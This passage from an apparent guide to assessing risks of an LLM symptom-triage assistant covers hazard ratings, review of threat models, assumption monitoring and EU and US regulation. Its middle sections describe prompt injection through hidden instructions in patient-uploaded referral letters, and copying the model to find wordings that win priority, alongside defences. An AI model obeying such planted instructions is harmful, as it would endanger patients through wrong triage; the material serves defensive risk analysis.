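The clinic therefore has to consider how easy the attack is. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) rates likelihood from 1 to 5 by how much clinical knowledge and technical skill the attacker's easiest route requires. Prompt injection gets a 4 because it requires little of either. Multiplying this by an impact of 5 gives misdiagnosis of critical illness a score of 20, the highest of the paper's four risks. Corrupted medication advice scores 16, unauthorised procedures 12 and mixing up patients' information 9. These scores are judgements, but a lack of past attacks doesn't lower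 them. The clinic should rate the hazard 1A until it has a defence that withstands adaptive testing.

The simplest defence is to withhold letters from the assistant, but a letter may contain the information that shows a case is urgent. A better defence is to rate each case twice, with and without the letter, and have ordinary code keep the more urgent rating. The run that reads the letter outputs only a rating, never text for the patient. A hidden instruction can then raise the urgency but not lower it. If the letter alone raised the urgency, a nurse checks the case before giving the patient priority. The severity can reasonably fall from 1 to 4, because the worst this attack can now do is waste a nurse's time.

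The booking analysis left out model extraction because the clinic would lose nothing if somebody copied the model. That reason no longer holds for triage, because someone with a copy could try thousands of wordings unobserved to find one that wins priority. However, a patient can also win priority by falsely reporting chest pain, as people can on the phone, so a copy is useful mainly for finding wording that a nurse wouldn't find suspicious. Having a nurse phone each patient before giving out an urgent appointment would address lies, discovered wordings and tampered letters.

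### Requirements and the decision

| Hazard | Requirement | Check | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed emergency | Only a nurse may tell a patient that care can wait, and the escalation rule runs on every message | The rule catches at least 80% of test emergencies that the assistant missed | 1C, provisionally |
| Second language | Unclear messages and untested languages go straight to a nurse, with an interpreter if needed | Translated test messages every quarter, with results for each language | 1C, provisionally |
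| Needless referrals | The clinic states its cost ratio, and a nurse phones before sending anyone to hospital unless the escalation rule applies | The assistant flags at most 15% of non-urgent conversations | 4A |
| Hidden instructions | A letter can raise a rating but never lower it | Testers who know the defence try to lower one | 4A |
| Copied model | A nurse phones before giving out an urgent appointment | A weekly search for repeated wording | 4B |
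| Staff who stop checking | The nurse reads the patient's own words and doesn't see the assistant's rating | The nurse catches at least 95% of 20 planted cases a month, averaged over a year | 1C, provisionally |

The nurse needs the patient's own words because a summary can leave out a symptom. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing.

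Overall accuracy would be a useless check, because an assistant that labeled every conversation non-urgent would be right 99% of the time. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) measures the share of urgent and emergency cases that a model identifies, and separately counts cases whose urgency the model severely underrates.

The tests should also include misleading details. In borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that the recommendation changed 13.3% of the time when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they hadn't. ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline in all 16 responses to a patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results.

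The clinic can allow the new use, restrict it or refuse it. In the full version, the assistant tells patients immediately that they can wait, and a nurse who sees its ratings reviews the conversations later. Until the clinic has tested whether the nurse's judgment is independent of the assistant's, the risk rating could be anything from 1B to 1D. The clinic should assume 1B, which rules this version out.

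Patients can still be harmed if the assistant refuses to triage symptoms. If they phone a nurse instead, and the nurse catches 95% of the month's 20 emergencies, the clinic still misses one. The Codex rules would class the existing phone line as 1A and require the clinic to stop it. A fixed limit is therefore a poor guide, and the clinic should compare the assistant with the service patients would otherwise get.

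The best decision is to restrict how the assistant is used. It may direct a patient to emergency help when the escalation rule applies. Otherwise it passes the conversation to a nurse and marks urgent cases for an immediate call. If it misses an emergency, a nurse still assesses the patient, as on the phone line. The provisional 1C risk rating is formally unacceptable, but the medical director could reasonably accept it because the phone line alone does worse.

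This comparison depends on how accurate the assistant is. If it missed 52% of emergencies, and nurses relied on it as much as the radiologists relied on their suggestions, the clinic would miss between 1.1 and 1.7 emergencies a month, more than with nurses alone. The clinic should therefore first record the assistant's ratings for a few months without acting on them.

At three minutes per conversation, the nurses spend 100 hours a month reading. Outside opening hours, the assistant should only book appointments and show the emergency number. If the clinic can't pay for the nurses' time, the clinic should not use the assistant for symptom triage, because the case for the restricted version depends on the nurses' review.

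### A published assessment of a similar assistant

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) assess a representative healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, retrieves health records and uses outside tools. They start from three possible attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to records. For each goal they draw an attack-defence tree, a diagram that breaks the goal into the steps an attacker could take and shows which defences hinder each step.

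They score the steps with CVSS, a standard scale for software vulnerabilities. Its exploitability score reflects whether an attacker can work remotely, how complex the attack is, what access it requires and whether a user must act. They give each step the score of a similar published vulnerability. Where an attacker can choose between steps, the score of the easiest one applies. In the prompt injection path, the attacker must first gain control of what reaches the model and then inject the instruction, so the path takes the score of the harder stage. They then add 3.6 for impact to get the overall score out of 10.

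| Defences against prompt injection | Exploitability | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Tying sessions to a known device | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Defences against all five ways of gaining control | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Safeguards on the prompt only | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Defences against all five, plus human approval of high-impact actions | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Human approval doesn't change the score in the last row, because the first stage is already as hard as the second. But in the clinic's calculation, an independent nurse cuts missed emergencies by a factor of 20. Logging and alerts don't change the CVSS score either, because they don't make an individual attack harder, although Nagaraja and Bahsi accept that they reduce the overall risk. The number of patients affected by the hidden letter depends on how long it takes someone to notice it.

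The five ways of gaining control are a hijacked account, a hijacked device, a malicious user, a stolen key and an intercepted connection. They don't include an honest patient uploading a tampered letter, so the clinic could adopt all five defences and lower its score to 1.62 without protecting against this.

Khlaaf objects that CVSS measures individual vulnerabilities and doesn't model threats to a system's design. Nagaraja and Bahsi respond to a similar concern by scoring whole paths, and argue that published vulnerabilities give an early assessment a firmer basis than opinion alone. But most of their paths start with the same score, 7.5. They say the scores are mainly for ranking and comparing defences, and they haven't tested them against real attacks.

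Their assessment covers only attackers, so it omits the four of the clinic's six hazards that need no attacker, such as an assistant that misjudges an asthma attack or a nurse who stops reading. However, the trees include attacks that the clinic's table lacks, such as taking over another patient's session, tampering with the model, and flooding the assistant with requests until it stops working. The clinic should add these to its threat model and give patients another way to reach a nurse if the assistant fails.

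## Reviewing the analysis and reopening it after a change

Before the clinic's medical director relies on the new hazard analysis, someone who didn't write it should review it. A reviewer who only considers whether the document seems reasonable will probably overlook what is missing. It is better to use tests that the analysis can fail, and to agree beforehand on what counts as failure.

### Tests an analysis can fail

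The reviewer can start by tracing each safety claim to an entry in the assumption register, and each entry to its evidence. The analysis fails if a claim has no entry, an entry has no evidence, or the evidence supports a different claim. Training records, for example, don't show that staff notice wrong prices. The reviewer should also trace each excluded threat back to the assumption that excludes it.

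In a long analysis, the reviewer might trace every claim about severe harm and a random sample of the rest. If six of 60 claims have no support, a sample of 10 has a 32% chance of missing all six, compared with 3% for a sample of 25. Tracing every claim still wouldn't reveal assumptions that nobody wrote down.

To check that the analysis covers every interface, the reviewer lists the interfaces from the running system's settings, permissions and network traffic, because the team's diagram may be out of date. The analysis fails if any interface has neither a listed attacker nor a reason for excluding one. An analysis can pass this check and still have incomplete entries. For example, "A customer can ask questions" fills the row for the chat window but leaves out that the same customer could copy the model.

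The reviewer should also compare the analysis with at least two catalogues of attacks, since a team that used only OWASP's list could miss model extraction. The team must show where it dealt with each catalogued attack or explain why the attack doesn't apply. This comparison can't reveal attacks that are missing from every catalogue, or harms that can occur without an attacker.

For the last test, an independent team receives the intended use and access to the system, but not the original team's lists, and writes its own scenarios. The analysis fails if it neither covers nor explicitly excludes one of the severe scenarios. The overlap between the two teams' lists gives a rough estimate of how many scenarios both missed, as described earlier for threats. But people with the same training may miss the same scenarios, so the clinic's independent team should include a nurse and a patient as well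 as engineers.

An organisation can also test its reviewers by deleting a few important entries from the copy of the analysis they review. If they miss most of the deletions, their approval is weak evidence that the analysis is complete.

### How seven Dutch organisations review threat models

For *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024), Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security practitioners at seven large organisations. The participants agreed that threat models need periodic reassessment, but their organisations mostly made each model once and rarely updated it. None had software that triggered a reassessment when a system changed, and one participant said the documentation they received was "almost never up-to-date".

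Development teams usually handled the follow-up themselves, so it depended on their time and on the product owner's priorities. Threat modelling sessions tended to end when nobody had new ideas or the group had covered every element of the diagram. Running out of ideas is weak evidence that the analysis is complete, since the students in Scandariato and colleagues' study missed many threats without realising it.

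Teams often checked their systems with penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The tests frequently turned up problems that teams had known about but not fixed. One participant suggested also using them to find threats and false assumptions that the threat model had missed. This would help find missed attacks, but a penetration test wouldn't show that a nurse had stopped reading conversations.

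Most participants wanted teams to choose threat modelling for themselves. One warned that under compliance requirements people "will just not write stuff down anymore". That would be a serious problem, because a reviewer can't trace an unwritten assumption. But teams evidently don't often reassess voluntarily. A reasonable compromise is to require teams to state briefly, before each release, which register entries the change affects. They then do more work only if the answer shows it is needed.

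The sample was small, and most participants were advocates of threat modelling at organisations with their own security teams. The finding that updates are rare is more convincing coming from advocates, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem. The interviews ended in February 2023, before most companies had deployed language models, so practice may have changed since.

### Monitoring assumptions

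In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) proposes monitoring the assumptions behind a safety design. Her "leading indicators" are warning signs that an assumption has failed or become dangerously weak. Collecting a lot of data doesn't remove the need to choose what to monitor. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA was collecting 600 metrics a month, and according to Leveson none of them helped to predict the loss.

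She distinguishes two kinds of monitoring. A signpost is a foreseeable change, such as new construction near a plant, for which designers plan a response. Assumption checking means asking, while the system is running, whether each assumption still holds, which can reveal unplanned changes.

Leveson would monitor assumptions that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, rather than select them by estimated likelihood, because such estimates can be badly wrong. Boeing assumed one battery failure in 10 million flight hours for its 787 aircraft, but two occurred in the first 52,000 hours, a rate about 385 times as high.

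Checking assumptions is difficult because almost any of them could fail. Leveson says that checking them isn't expensive, which is true of comparing two lists of accounts but less true of testing nurses every month. A team could reserve the expensive checks for assumptions whose failure could lead to severe harm.

The table turns three of the clinic's assumptions into measurements, again with illustrative numbers.

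| Assumption | Measurement | When to investigate | When to restrict the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 of the 2,000 symptom conversations each month are urgent | Cases that nurses confirm as urgent | More than 30 in a month | More than 40 in a month: take no more symptom messages until extra nurses are on duty |
| Nurses have time to read every conversation | Median time a conversation stays open | Under two minutes for a week | Under one minute for a day: send patients to the phone line |
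| Hardly anyone tampers with referral letters | Letters that raise the urgency rating by themselves, normally 8 of 400 a month | 16 or more in a month | One letter with an instruction to the assistant: nurses read all letters themselves |

A threshold has to allow for chance variation. If urgent cases average 20 a month and occur independently, more than 30 will occur in about 1.3% of months, or about one false alarm every six years. If the average doubled to 40, the clinic would exceed the threshold in about 94% of months. Lowering the threshold to 25 would detect smaller increases but cause a false alarm about every nine months.

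Reading time is easy to measure, but it is weaker evidence than the planted cases described earlier, which test more directly whether nurses notice emergencies. A nurse can leave a conversation open while doing something else, so reading time is useful mainly as an early sign between those tests.

Warnings also need someone who will act on them. Leveson describes the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, where staff had turned off a refrigeration unit and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed a possible early warning. An audit two years earlier had identified many of the plant's faults, but the company didn't make sure anyone corrected them. At the clinic, the manager responsible for staffing shouldn't be able to relax the reading-time threshold on their own.

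### Changes that should reopen the analysis

Some changes are predictable enough to serve as signposts. The table lists eight, with the part of the analysis to redo first.

| Change | What may no longer hold | What to redo first |
|---|---|---|
| New users | Users can recognise errors and have no reason to attack | Severity ratings and the list of attackers |
| A new data source | Only trusted people write what the model reads | The interface list and prompt injection tests |
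| A new tool | A wrong answer can't become an action | Permissions and the worst outcome of misusing them |
| A new model version | The measured failure rates and refusals | The original tests, then new ones for new abilities |
| Fine-tuning | Safeguards still work, and the model holds no private data | Safeguard tests and any exclusion of model extraction |
| More detailed outputs | Copying the model takes too many queries | The estimate of what an attacker could collect |
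| Less human checking | Someone corrects most errors | Every hazard whose rating relies on that person |
| A newly published attack | The attack costs too much or needs rare skills | Excluded attackers, followed by an adaptive test |

A change doesn't always require a complete new analysis. The team can redo the parts that depend on the affected register entries and record why the rest still holds. The team may not hear about every change, because a supplier can update a model without telling its customers. The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates, and the weekly test questions suggested earlier for detecting altered responses can also reveal an unannounced one.

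Small changes can also add up. If a team allows any update that raises the failure rate by less than 25%, five updates that each raise it by 20% will all pass, but together they make failures about 2.5 times as frequent. The team should compare each version with the last one it fully assessed. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) similarly recommends applying the operational design domain consistently throughout a system's life.

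### European law as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act makes some of this work a legal duty for "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use. A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and supplies it under its own name. Regulators look for the intended purpose in the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation.

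Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and to keep the assessment up to date throughout the system's life.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It lists poisoned data and models, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but it fits the description of an adversarial input. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, high-risk systems count as meeting these cybersecurity requirements if they meet certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

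A change of purpose can also move legal duties from one organisation to another. Under the current text of the AI Act, reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system) becomes a provider if it changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, in a way that makes it high-risk. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so if the clinic were in the EU, moving the system from booking to triage could make the clinic a provider. It would then be responsible for risk management, technical documentation and assessing whether the system complies with the Act.

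Article 25 doesn't specify what a deployer has to do to "modify" a purpose. Rewriting the assistant's instructions and inviting patients to describe their symptoms would presumably count. It is less clear whether one nurse pasting a patient's message into a general chatbot would. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on the article.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act doesn't settle who is responsible after a customer modifies a general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it. It discusses treating the result as a new model if the modification uses a third of the original training compute, which is far more than a clinic would use.

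The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 25, so none of them applies yet.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Already in force | Duties for general-purpose models, including cybersecurity for those with "systemic risk" |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices |
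| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then.

For most high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin, the Act will apply only if their design later changes significantly. This gives owners a reason to describe changes as minor or to postpone improvements. A dated record of each change and the register entries it affected would make it easier for a regulator to check claims that a change was minor.

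### Intended use and planned changes in US device law

US law excludes software for administrative support, including appointment schedules, from its definition of a medical device. So the clinic's booking assistant would not be a device, but adding triage could make it one. A separate exclusion covers some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for those recommendations. It doesn't cover advice given directly to patients.

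The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer a device's intended use from its design and from its maker's claims and advertising. Under the common 510(k) route, the FDA clears a new device by comparing it with one already on the market. The maker of a cleared device needs a new submission before making a major change to its intended use or a change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness.

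Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorise some changes to a device in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". Under FDA guidance, the plan describes the changes, how the maker will test and introduce them, and their benefits and risks. A maker could then retrain a model on new data without another submission if the results met the plan's criteria. The plan can't authorise changes that take the device outside its intended use.

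These plans work much like Leveson's signposts. They let makers improve devices without a new review each time, but only in ways the makers can foresee. A plan for retraining doesn't cover how a hospital should respond to a newly published attack.

### When a supplier forbids a use

Suppose the clinic uses its assistant for medical triage even though the supplier's terms prohibit it. One view is that the clinic must act, because it chose the new use, knows its patients and can put a nurse between the assistant and the patient, while the supplier may never have tested the assistant for triage. The clinic also learns from the ban that the supplier is unwilling to stand behind its product for this use.

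The amended Article 25 largely reflects this view. When a deployer becomes a provider, the original provider normally has to supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. A large company that fails to do so can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But these duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one.

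The opposing view is that a ban costs the supplier almost nothing, and the supplier may still profit from the forbidden use. The supplier also sees problems across many customers that no single clinic would notice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) partly support this view. Under the non-binding draft, a system counts as intended for high-risk uses if the supplier's examples or marketing promote them, even if the terms exclude them. The same applies to a system presented as suitable for almost anything, without consistent limits.

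DLA Piper (2026) warns that this may be a demanding standard, because many suppliers advertise general-purpose systems for areas such as recruitment and legal research. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be hard to determine. Still, it seems fair to expect a supplier's advertising to match its terms. It is harder to justify expecting the supplier to detect every forbidden use, because it would have to inspect customers' conversations and might suspend a clinic that was only using the system to book appointments.

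Under the exception in Article 25, a clinic that ignores the ban could become responsible for a system whose known failures the supplier doesn't have to disclose. This may discourage some clinics, but if one goes ahead, its patients bear the extra risk. A better rule would let the supplier refuse technical help but still require it to disclose any dangerous failures it knows about. Disclosure would place little burden on the supplier and wouldn't imply that it approves of the use.

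The clinic should act first, because it decides whether to start using the assistant for triage. It can get written permission, find a supplier that allows triage, or keep the assistant for bookings. If it ignores the supplier's ban on triage, the supplier could close the clinic's account at any time and leave patients' messages unanswered, which is itself a hazard. Once the supplier knows about the triage, it should either enforce the ban, with enough notice for patients to reach a nurse another way, or permit the use and share what it knows. It shouldn't keep taking the clinic's money while relying on the ban to avoid responsibility.
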